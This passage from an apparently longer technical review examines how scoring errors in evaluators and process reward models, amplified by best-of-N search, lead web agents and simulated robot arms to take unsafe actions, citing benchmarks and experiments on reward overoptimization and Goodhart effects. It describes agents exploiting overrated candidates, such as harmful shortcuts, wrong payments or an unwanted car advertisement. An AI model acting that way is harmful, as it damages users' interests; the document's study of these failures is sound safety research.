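The earlier example, in which the model scored a useful scroll too low, shows poor reasoning. Scrolling doesn't complete any checklist item by itself, so it is useful only for what it reveals.

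Web-Shepherd often misread the current state because it did not account for the effects of earlier actions. For example, if the agent has already applied a price filter, a second click on it may still get a high score, leading the agent to repeat the step. On some sites, the second click would turn the filter off.

More visual evidence doesn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. Adding screenshots to the page's text lowered the trajectory accuracy of the smaller, 3-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd from 55.0% to 42.5% on the cross-task set, but raised it slightly on WebArena. Wan and colleagues found that judges that read whole attempts also became less accurate when given more screenshots from the same attempt, even though the decisive one was always included. Meaningless images that made the input just as long didn't lower accuracy, so the problem seems to come from choosing among many similar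 screens, not just from the length of the input.

With a faulty checklist, such as one that includes a filter the site lacks, a reward model may wrongly credit an action that only looks like filtering. WebRewardBench's main results leave out much of this problem because they use reference checklists. On Mind2Web tasks from unfamiliar kinds of website, Web-Shepherd's trajectory accuracy fell from 61.2% with reference checklists to 43.8% with checklists it generated itself.

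Kim and colleagues also plotted the scores over 30 successful and 30 failed attempts. The scores rose steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures. A flat score could therefore be a sign that an agent is stuck, but the scores would not reveal that an agent is making good progress by harmful means.

### What the tests leave out

All these benchmarks label actions right or wrong without recording how much damage a wrong one would do. In WebRewardBench, the most common wrong action is a click, and few wrong clicks are dangerous. Suppose 8 of its 776 steps included a dangerous action, such as paying the wrong person. An evaluator that chose the dangerous action all eight times and was right on every other step would have a step accuracy of 99%.

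The web and tool tests also always include a correct candidate, so they don't measure whether an evaluator can reject every candidate. The researchers removed many ambiguous cases because they needed reliable labels. This makes the tests fairer, but it leaves out some of the choices on which an evaluator most needs testing.

The wrong actions in a test may not resemble the ones a search would produce. In Kim and colleagues' test, they are a few proposals from three models, made at points along a successful human path. A search produces many more candidates, often from pages that no competent person would have reached, and then selects the one the evaluator scores highest. Suppose that one wrong action in 200 gets a mistakenly high score. A test with four wrong actions per step would include such an action in only about 2% of steps, while a search that considers 50 wrong actions would include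 at least one about 22% of the time.

Attackers can also write page content to mislead an evaluator. Even without this, an evaluator's good performance on held-out examples is weak evidence of safety. In Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments, it did not predict how safely the robot planned.

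## How scoring errors turn into unsafe actions

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action favours candidates that the evaluator has overrated. This effect grows with the number of candidates, even if the evaluator's error rate stays the same. If the overrated actions are harmless, the agent merely performs worse than its scores suggest, but if they are harmful, considering more candidates makes the agent more dangerous.

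### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three candidate actions each have a true value of 0, and the evaluator scores them with random errors from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because picking the highest score means picking the candidate with the most favorable error. With 10 candidates the highest score averages 1.54, and with 75 about 2.4, though the true value of the chosen action is still 0. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this as a general problem for anyone who ranks options by imperfect estimates.

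The candidate with the highest score has, on average, a score at least as high as its true value, even when the candidates aren't equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that assumes only that each score is right on average. The chosen candidate's score is at least as high as that of the best candidate, the one with the highest true value, and its true value is no higher. The chosen candidate's error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best candidate's. Which candidate is best depends on true values and not on scores, so the best candidate's error averages zero, and the chosen candidate's error must average zero or more.

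A disappointing score doesn't by itself mean a bad choice. Let *V* be an action's true value and *X* the evaluator's error, so that the score is *V* + *X*. If the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the part of a score that is real:

average true value at a given score = score × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

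When true values and errors vary equally, half of any score is real. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the averages are:

| Candidates | Top score | True value of the chosen action | True value with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 75 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 2.40 |

The agent does better with every extra candidate, so the search is worth doing here. The scores cause trouble only if something other than the search relies on them. For example, a developer might let the agent act alone when an action scores at least 1.5. With 10 candidates, the average top score is 2.18, which is above that threshold, but the chosen action is worth only 1.09 on average.

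An agent can choose the worse action when the evaluator is less certain about some candidates than others. Suppose true values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A familiar action scores 0.7 with a typical error of 0.05, and an unfamiliar one scores 0.8 with a typical error of 0.3. After adjusting for these errors, 94% of the familiar action's lead over the average is real but only 31% of the unfamiliar one's, so their expected values are 0.69 and 0.59. An agent that compares raw scores takes the unfamiliar action, even though its expected value is lower.

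### One missed candidate in a hundred

Safety depends on where the evaluator's mistakes fall in the ranking. Suppose the policy proposes an unsafe action one time in ten, and the evaluator never rejects a safe action but misses one unsafe action in ten. Of 1,000 candidates, 900 are then safe, 90 are unsafe and rejected, and 10 are unsafe but not rejected. The evaluator classifies 99% of candidates correctly, which would be an excellent result on any of the benchmarks described so far. The agent executes the highest-scoring candidate that the evaluator hasn't rejected, and does nothing if it has rejected them all.

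If the unsafe candidates the evaluator missed score like safe ones, the agent in effect picks at random from the 910 that remain. About 1.1% of its actions are then unsafe (10 in 910), however many candidates it considers. Over a 20-step task, if mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 1 − 0.989²⁰, or about 20%, compared with 88% without the evaluator.

If the missed candidates always score highest, the agent takes one whenever one is present. The chance of that at each step is

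1 − 0.99^*N*

and it rises quickly with *N*:

| Candidates per step | Unsafe actions if missed candidates score like safe ones | Unsafe steps if missed candidates always score highest | Same, at least one in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 18% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 9.6% | 87% |
| 75 | 1.1% | 53% | nearly 100% |

The two rates for a single candidate differ because 1.1% is a share of the actions taken and 1.0% is a share of all steps, including those where the agent does nothing. With 11 or more candidates, this agent is less safe than one with no evaluator, which acts unsafely at 10% of steps.

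The ranking can also make unsafe actions rarer. If the unsafe candidates that the evaluator missed always scored below the safe ones, the agent would take one only when it had no safe candidate, which happens at about four steps in a million with five candidates. The evaluator's accuracy is 99% in all of these cases, so they can't be distinguished by counting its mistakes alone.

Real evaluators probably fall in between, but they can cause harm even if only a small share of their mistakes get the highest scores. If one in ten of the unsafe candidates that an evaluator misses scores highest and the other nine score like safe ones, about 8% of steps are unsafe with 75 candidates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the general rule for an agent that picks the top-scoring candidate. As the number of candidates grows, the quality of the agent's choices approaches the quality of the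 candidates in the highest-scoring group, whatever the evaluator's average accuracy.

Unsafe actions that the reward model misses may well rank near the top, because a harmful shortcut can score higher than the careful route, as in the browser-history example.

Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent comes to take an unsafe action. In an accepted unsafe choice, the evaluator predicts the violation, but the action's progress score outweighs the penalty. This can happen even if every prediction is correct, and a developer can prevent it with a rule that excludes any action predicted to be unsafe. In a missed unsafe choice, the evaluator predicts no violation and the action causes one. The rule can't prevent this because the evaluator's prediction is the same as for a safe action, so preventing it requires information that the evaluator doesn't have.

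### Steps at which the agent should stop

The constant rate of 1.1% assumed that every step was equally risky. But at some steps there is almost no safe way to continue, and the agent should stop and ask the user. Suppose that only 5% of the policy's proposals at such a step are safe, and the evaluator still approves one in ten unsafe actions. Out of 1,000 candidates, it approves all 50 safe ones and 95 of the 950 unsafe ones, so about two thirds of the actions it approves are unsafe.

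With one candidate, the evaluator rejects the proposal 85.5% of the time and the agent stops, so it acts unsafely at 9.5% of these steps. With 20 candidates, the evaluator approves at least one 96% of the time, and the agent acts unsafely at 63% of these steps. The evaluator's error rate is the same in both cases, but with more proposals it is more likely to approve an unsafe one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect in programming. A model wrote solutions until one passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests, which served as the evaluator. The researchers then ran a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted program was correct. An accepted program that failed the larger set was a false positive, equivalent to an unsafe action that the evaluator misses.

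False positives became more common as the model made more attempts. The attempts were independent, but the model solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving tasks on which a passing program was more likely to be wrong. Weaker models also produced more false positives. Some models' passing programs were wrong so often that even unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

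Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though they did not count computing time. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. For an agent, an unwanted payment can easily cost more than four times what a completed task is worth.

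The exact numbers don't carry over to agents, because the ordinary tests never rejected a correct program and the effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The pattern does appear in mathematical reasoning, though. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that measured accuracy was higher with automatic grading than with manual grading, however many samples were drawn. This held both for selection by whole solution and for selection by single step.

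### Rare large errors and errors tied to harm

In the table of normal errors, true value kept rising with the number of candidates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) investigates when this stops being true. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper considers actions whose score *V* + *X* exceeds a threshold, and examines how their average true value *V* changes as the threshold rises. Adding candidates is similar to raising the threshold, because it raises the score needed to win.

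Whether searching harder leads to better actions depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a light enough tail, as a normal distribution does, average true value rises without limit as the search selects for higher scores, provided that true value itself has no upper limit. If the error has a much heavier tail than true value, average true value falls back to the level of a random action, even though the scores are very high.

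Whether a high score indicates a good action depends on how common large errors are. Suppose an action's score is its true value plus an independent error, both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true value and the error are then about ten billion times more likely to both exceed 5 than the error is to exceed 10 by itself, so an action that scores 10 is usually both excellent and overrated. Now suppose the true value has the same distribution, but the error exceeds any large number *x* with probability 1/*x*³. The error then exceeds 10 once in 1,000 candidates, which is over 400,000 times more likely than both exceeding 5. Nearly every action that scores 10 is now an ordinary one with a huge error.

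Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open language reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They examined the scores of tens of thousands of random and generated texts, and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. Many scores for agents are even safer in this respect because they are bounded. Web-Shepherd's scores, for instance, always lie between 0 and 1, so one action can outscore another by no more than 1.

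Bounding the score doesn't remove the problem, because the harm may be unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to take huge losses into account if its reward were cut off at some level. WebDreamer's ratings have the same limitation because they can't go below 0.

Even light-tailed errors can make the search fail if they depend on an action's true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The evaluator scores very good and very bad actions exactly, but its scores for mediocre actions, those worth between −1 and 1, have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality. Yet about one candidate in 200 is a mediocre action that scores above 5, while only about one in 3.5 million is an action worth that much. An agent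 that compares enough candidates and takes the highest-scoring one will therefore nearly always take a mediocre action.

An evaluator is a safety concern if its largest errors occur on harmful actions. This is quite plausible because harmful actions are rare in training data, and the fact that makes them harmful is often missing from the page. The optimistic table's assumption of independent errors is convenient, but Kwa and colleagues write that independence seems not to hold in practice.

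Asking several evaluators helps only with the errors they don't share. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If each of nine independent judgements wrongly approves an action with probability 0.3, a majority vote lowers the chance of approval to 10%, but if that probability is 0.7, the vote raises it to 90%.

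### A measurement in language models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured in 2022 how true quality changes as selection becomes more intense. Paying people to grade so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. A language model then wrote many answers to each prompt, a smaller reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

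At first the gold score rose with the number of answers, and then it fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. The curve for best-of-*n* selection was

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the small reward model and *d* measures how far selection has moved the choice away from a random answer. For best-of-*n*, *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* grows very slowly. It is about 1.8 for 75 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully with 60,000.

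With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 with 10 answers, peaks at 1.0 with about 150, and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. A developer who tested only up to 100 answers would see steady improvement.

Independent normal noise can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers that lie outside the small model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models and more training data made the fall less severe. A larger policy did not, since one with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same *d* as one with 1.2 billion. A more capable policy alone therefore offers little protection against a weak evaluator.

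These experiments used GPT-3 models to write text and another model in place of human judges. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and derived a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. Their law fits best-of-*N* selection closely too. Neither law predicts how many candidates it would take for a web agent or a robot to start doing worse.

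### How much of the gain is guaranteed

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) bounds the worst effect that scoring errors can have, without assuming anything about the shape of those errors. The paper is about robots that plan by search, but the bound applies to any agent that chooses among *N* candidates.

The comparison is with picking a candidate at random. Give each candidate a weight *w*, its chance of selection divided by its chance under a random pick. A random pick gives every candidate a weight of 1. Best-of-*N* gives the top-scoring candidate a weight of *N* and the rest 0. The average weight is 1 either way. With *V* as true value and *X* as error again, the gains over a random pick are

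true gain = average of (*w* − 1)*V*

estimated gain = average of (*w* − 1)(*V* + *X*)

The proof takes four steps:

1. Subtracting the true gain from the estimated gain leaves the average of (*w* − 1)*X*.
2. The values *w* − 1 average zero, so subtracting the mean error from every *X* doesn't change the result. An error that all candidates share is therefore harmless.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is no larger in size than the product of the two root mean squares (the square root of the average square).
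4. The root mean square of the errors around their mean is their standard deviation, which Bakshi and Bose call the spread of the error. The root mean square of *w* − 1 is the distance that selection has moved from a random pick.

The result is

|estimated gain − true gain| ≤ spread of the error × distance moved

For best-of-*N*, *w* − 1 is *N* − 1 for the selected candidate and −1 for each of the other *N* − 1. The average square is ((*N* − 1)² + (*N* − 1))/*N* = *N* − 1, so the distance moved is √(*N* − 1).

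Suppose the scores are roughly normal with a spread of 1 and the errors have a spread of 0.5. The guaranteed gain is the average top score minus the most that errors could account for:

| Candidates | Estimated gain | Largest possible shortfall, 0.5 × √(*N* − 1) | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.87 | +0.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.50 | +0.04 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.94 | −0.17 |
| 75 | 2.40 | 4.30 | −1.90 |

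As *N* increases, the estimated gain grows very slowly, while the possible shortfall grows with the square root of *N*. With 12 or more candidates, the agent is no longer guaranteed to do better than a random pick. Staying closer to a random pick helps. For example, choosing at random among the top four of 16 candidates moves the agent a distance of only √3, or about 1.73, and guarantees a gain of about 0.34.

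The bound describes the worst case, in which the errors correlate perfectly with selection. In best-of-*N*, this happens when the evaluator overrates the winner and makes the same error on every other candidate, much like the case where missed candidates always score highest. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of true value, the true gain with 16 candidates would average about 1.3 instead of −0.17. A developer who doesn't know how the errors arise can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

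Bakshi and Bose also show that if the errors vary as much as the scores do, no selection method can guarantee a gain. By the same inequality, the estimated gain is at most the spread of the scores times the distance moved. If the spread of the errors is at least as large as that of the scores, the possible shortfall is at least as large as the estimated gain, so the best guarantee is zero gain, the same as not searching.

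A single mistake can push an evaluator past this limit if the action it misjudges is harmful enough. For the lamp buyer, an unwanted order was worth −5. If one candidate in 16 places such an order and the evaluator scores it 0.8, that score is 5.8 too high. Even if the other 15 scores are perfect, the errors have a spread of about 1.4. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a spread above 0.5, so they don't guarantee that searching is better than choosing at random.

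To use the bound, a developer must know the spread of the errors on the agent's own candidates, which benchmark accuracy doesn't provide. Bakshi and Bose estimate the spread from comparisons of such candidates and use it in a rule that limits how hard a robot searches.

### Errors over a whole task

An agent chooses an action at every step, so it has many chances to meet a candidate that the evaluator overrates. Bakshi and Bose show that in a deterministic environment, a robot's total gain or loss relative to its original policy is a sum over the steps of the task. The sum includes the gain or loss from each selection, along with the effects of random variation in the proposals and of consequences beyond the robot's planning horizon. A small expected loss at each step can therefore add up to a large total loss.

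The 20% figure for a 20-step task assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent. If the evaluator always misreads a certain button, for example, its mistakes will cluster in the tasks that contain that button. Fewer tasks then go wrong, but those that do may include several unsafe actions. The average is 0.22 unsafe actions per task in either case.

The calculation also used the same evaluator accuracy for every step, which is probably too optimistic. Suppose the agent looking for a red Toyota clicks "Sell your car" by mistake. This opens a form with fields for make, colour and price. An evaluator trained on buyers' tasks may never have scored an action on this page, but the fields match its checklist, so it gives high scores for entering "Toyota", "red" and "$2,000". The agent ends up publishing an advertisement for a car the user doesn't own. The first click was harmless, but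 it brought the agent to a page where the evaluator's scores were much less reliable.

Suppose 1.1% of actions are unsafe on familiar pages and 5% on unfamiliar ones. At each step on a familiar page, the agent has a 5% chance of moving to an unfamiliar one, and after that it stays on unfamiliar pages. The chance of at least one unsafe action in 20 steps is then about 38%, compared with 20% if the agent stayed on familiar pages, even though the evaluator's accuracy on familiar pages is the same in both cases.

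More intense search can make such detours more frequent, because an evaluator is most likely to give mistakenly high scores in unfamiliar states. Bakshi and Bose found that in nearly all the robot tasks where search did harm, the evaluator ranked candidates less accurately in the states that intense search reached than in those the original policy visited. Training the evaluator more on the original policy's states would not necessarily correct those rankings, since the search may lead the robot to different states.

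## What happens when an agent searches harder

Researchers can't tell from benchmark accuracy whether a wider search will help, so they have also tested whole agents, either by swapping the evaluator or by raising the number of candidates. Nearly all the tests on web agents count completed tasks, and the best evidence on safety comes from a simulated robot arm.

### Web agents with better and worse evaluators

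Kim and colleagues also ran their WebArena-Lite comparison with a weaker policy, GPT-4o-mini, using five candidates per step. The table shows success rates for both policies, with the number of completed tasks out of 165 in brackets.

| Evaluator | GPT-4o-mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None, one action per step | 23.64% (39) | 31.52% (52) |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.75% (26) | not reported |
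| GPT-4o-mini with checklist | 24.24% (40) | 26.67% (44) |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.12% (53) | 36.97% (61) |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.55% (57) | 39.39% (65) |

When GPT-4o-mini used a checklist to choose among its own proposals, the number of tasks it completed barely changed. When it chose among GPT-4o's proposals, GPT-4o completed eight fewer tasks, five of them on GitLab. A likely reason is that GPT-4o's first proposal is right more often, so a weak evaluator does more damage by overruling it. When Web-Shepherd 8B did the choosing, GPT-4o-mini completed more tasks than GPT-4o did alone.

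These are single comparisons on a small benchmark. GPT-4o gained 13 tasks, and if the runs were independent, chance would produce such a gain about 7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini gained 18 tasks, which chance would produce about 1.5% of the time under the same assumption.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* also paired policies with stronger evaluators, which chose among the terminal commands the policies proposed. On their own, the two policies solved about 47% and 73% of the tasks, and the two evaluators solved about 82% and 88%. Choosing from four or eight commands at each step raised success by 5–10%, while choosing from two made little difference. The agents also took fewer steps and got stuck repeating failed commands less often. The evaluator was prompted to pick the command likely to make genuine progress, and a harmful shortcut can do well by that standard.

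Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, varied the number of candidates. Their agent first had no evaluator and simply took the most common proposal:

| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

On Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks on real websites, the agent did worse with every increase. Lee and colleagues suspect that the votes were split among actions that were worded differently but meant the same thing. When a language model chose among five candidates instead, success on Online-Mind2Web rose to 27.4%, and a vote over ten such choices raised it to 30.7%. On WebArena-Lite, however, success fell from 44.6% with ten judgements to 42.0% with twenty. The judge was most useful when the candidates differed. When most of them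 were the same correct action, it sometimes did harm by choosing a different one.

In mathematics, trained PRMs can also fail as the search grows. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that search guided by PRMs or outcome models beat repeated sampling with few samples but fell behind it as the number of samples grew. The scoring models sometimes discarded every valid line of reasoning, especially on hard or unfamiliar problems.

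### No measurement of harm for web agents

No published experiment seems to have counted a web or tool-using agent's harmful actions while increasing the number of candidates. Several come close. *Efficient Agents* (2025) tests up to four candidates per step, with a prompted GPT-4o as the PRM, but measures accuracy and cost. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) separates safe from unsafe successes in customer-service tasks, but varies the checks on the agent and not the amount of search. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) tests an agent by searching for unsafe things it might do.

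The closest measurement is for text answers. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) had a small language model write 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. A safety filter discarded the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring answer from the rest. A separate classifier, also imperfect, then labeled that answer safe or unsafe.

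With one answer per prompt, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 answers per prompt, the rate rose to 13.4% using a reward model called Beaver and fell to 6.8% using another called Skywork. The answers, the filter and the final classifier were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the answers.

Wachi and colleagues also separated the causes of harm. With 256 answers, every answer that passed the filter was unsafe in 1.6% of cases with either reward model. In the other harmful cases, a safe answer passed but an unsafe one scored higher, which happened 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. A developer who tested only the filter would not have known whether harm would rise or fall.

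This experiment involved selecting among complete answers. Wachi and colleagues suggest that a search that uses scores to decide what to generate next might amplify the filter's mistakes more, but they did not test this.

### A robot arm whose evaluator has known errors

Khattar and colleagues measured safety directly for an agent that acts step by step. Their policy, π0.5, takes camera images and an instruction and proposes movements for a simulated robot arm. The 60 test cases combine 20 instructions, such as handing over a soda can or putting an apple on a plate, with three levels of difficulty. The arm must avoid obstacles and simulated human hands, and must grasp some objects in a particular way. The policy attempted each case ten times.

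Every five control steps, the policy proposes between 1 and 75 short movements, and best-of-*N* selection picks one. The evaluator is a physics simulator that predicts the result of each movement, along with a formula that scores the prediction:

score = 0.5 × safety + 0.5 × progress

The safety score is 0 if the predicted movement breaks no constraint, and falls towards −1 as the number of violations increases. The progress score rewards approaching the object, grasping it, lifting it and moving it to its goal.

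Khattar and colleagues then added errors to the evaluator's predictions while leaving the arm and its surroundings unchanged. In one version, the predicted object positions had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. Because the researchers chose the errors, they could compare each score with the one a perfect evaluator would have given.

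| Evaluator | Candidates | Safe task completion | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Wrong object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| All three imperfect evaluators | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

With a perfect evaluator, considering 75 candidates cut violations by more than half. With imperfect evaluators, violations fell by only 1.2 percentage points, which is about a fifth as much and less than the standard error of about 1.4 points. On average, searching harder with an imperfect evaluator did not make the arm more dangerous, but made it little or no safer.

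The scores made the chosen movements look much better than they were. With wrong object positions and 75 candidates, the chosen movements had an average score of 0.190, while a perfect evaluator would have given them 0.020.

### Violations the evaluator did not predict

The average does not show that the kind of unsafe action the arm took changed. Some were accepted unsafe choices, in which progress outweighed a predicted violation. The formula subtracts 0.1 points for a violation in one of the five control steps and adds 0.2 for grasping the object, so the arm may brush against an obstacle to get hold of a mug. Others were missed unsafe choices, which the evaluator had predicted would be safe.

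To isolate the violations that the evaluator missed, Khattar and colleagues tried a stricter rule, which discards every candidate with a predicted violation and picks the remaining one with the most predicted progress. They applied it to saved decisions from the 40 cases at the two easier levels, using the evaluator with wrong object positions. The rule selected an action that actually broke a constraint at 95 decisions when it could choose from only the first five saved candidates, and at 161 when it could choose from all 75.

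Part of this increase may come from decisions at which the arm would otherwise have stopped. With five candidates, the evaluator predicted a violation for every candidate at 268 decisions, so the rule selected nothing, and Khattar and colleagues excluded those decisions from the count. With 50 or more candidates, the evaluator always approved at least one, so the larger search also acted at those 268 decisions, which may well have been the most dangerous.

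Missed choices were rare even with 75 candidates. The 60 cases together had about 20,000 saved decisions under this error, so the rate in the 40 easier cases was probably a little over 1%. But an attempt can include 40 decisions, and the number of attempts with at least two missed choices also grew with the number of candidates.

The other two errors produced a similar pattern under the ordinary scoring formula. Missed choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly, in 400 attempts each. Since violations did not become more common across all 60 cases, the extra missed choices probably replaced accepted ones, which are easier to prevent.

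### Where more candidates made the arm less safe

In some groups of tasks, violations did rise as the search grew:

| Tasks and evaluator error | Candidates | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working near people, hardest level; arm responds too strongly | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Avoiding obstacles, easiest level; arm responds too strongly | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
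| Avoiding obstacles, easiest level; wrong object positions | 30 → 75 | 32% → 20% | 14% → 18% |
| Placing a banana; arm responds too weakly | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

The arm completed the banana task in every attempt even as violations doubled, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have shown a perfect result.

Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and some of the groups they examined overlap. The samples are also small. The first three rows each have 50 attempts per setting, so the rise from 10% to 18% means nine attempts with a violation instead of five. The banana task had only ten attempts per setting, and violations rose from four to eight. Even if the true violation rate had stayed at 60%, chance would produce a rise at least that large about 5% of the time. With 60 cases and three kinds of error, a few such rises would be unsurprising.

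When the researchers increased the number of attempts per case from 10 to 18, the result for working near people held up best. Violations still rose from 13% to 20% as the number of candidates grew from 30 to 75, and safe completion fell from 77% to 64%. With a perfect evaluator, safe completion stayed above 80%. The first obstacle result became weaker.

Overrated candidates may not explain all of this. In both groups where the simulated arm responded too strongly, the average score of the chosen movements also fell when the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. Adding candidates did not always make results steadily worse. With wrong object positions, safe completion near people at the hardest level fell from 56% with five candidates to 48% with 30, then returned to 56% with 75.

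Some failures did no harm. With wrong object positions, the arm completed the soda handover in half its attempts with five candidates and in one of ten with 75 candidates. It violated no constraints in either case.

### Planning with learned preferences

Khattar and colleagues' evaluator was a simulator with artificial errors. Bakshi and Bose tested a learned evaluator, which is closer to a PRM. It learned from pairs of short recordings of a simulated robot, each labeled with the better recording.

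Their planner starts from a policy trained to imitate earlier behaviour. At each step, it makes 256 noisy variations of the policy's plan, scores them, and executes the first action of a weighted average. The weight of each plan is proportional to

exp(score / λ)

When λ is large, all the plans get about equal weight, so there is hardly any search. As λ approaches zero, the top-scoring plan gets all the weight, as in best-of-*N* selection. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle search and λ = 0.01 hard search. The planner used the exact simulator to predict motion, so any mistakes in ranking plans came from the scorer.

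The table shows the average true return, a measure of how well the robot did its task:

| Task and training labels | Policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 2,000 crowd-sourced | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, 2,000 crowd-sourced | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
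| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The largest loss was 76%, from 898 to 216. The policy alone opened the drawer in all ten runs, while hard search with the human-trained scorer failed in all 20. In the recorded episode Bakshi and Bose show, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. In hopping, by contrast, hard search did worse than the policy alone even with a perfect scorer. Each plan covered 20 steps, and the robot often fell over later than that.

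Ordinary accuracy tests did not show how well a scorer would judge the planner's proposals. The drawer scorer trained on 500 labels agreed with 88% of held-out labels, but its scores correlated only 0.07 with true value on the planner's proposals. By contrast, the hopping scorer's correlation was 0.08 on single steps from the labelled data and 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

The human-trained drawer scorer had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but gave the worst results. Bakshi and Bose traced this to 55 of its 300 training pairs, in which the person could not tell which recording was better. When they labelled all 300 pairs by true return instead, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. Removing 55 random pairs did not change that result, but when they removed the 55 close pairs, the drawer never opened. A planner compares many slight variations of one plan, so it needs a scorer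 that can rank close cases. The human labels lacked those cases, and the accuracy figure also excluded them.

The scorer's own estimates were also an unreliable warning. When the robot used the synthetic drawer labels and searched hard, the estimated value of its actions rose sharply while their true value fell. With the human labels, and on the plate task, the estimated value fell too.

Harder search sometimes helped. On a window-opening task, hard search raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. Random changes to the plan did little harm there, and using the scorer to select the better ones more than made up for it. On the drawer task, more labels helped. With 2,000 synthetic labels, going from gentle to hard search raised the return from 899 to 948. On the plate task, the return still fell from 977 to 319 with the same number of labels.

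Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-*N* selection of single actions, using a separate scorer. Taking one noisy action at each step gave a return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, choosing among 16 actions lowered these returns to 530 and 375. With a scorer trained on 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action on both tasks for every number of candidates tested. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) also reports consistent gains from a trained evaluator, for simulated agents that follow household instructions.

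These experiments measured how useful the robot was. A drawer that stays shut is a failure, but it harms nobody.

### The right action on the wrong object

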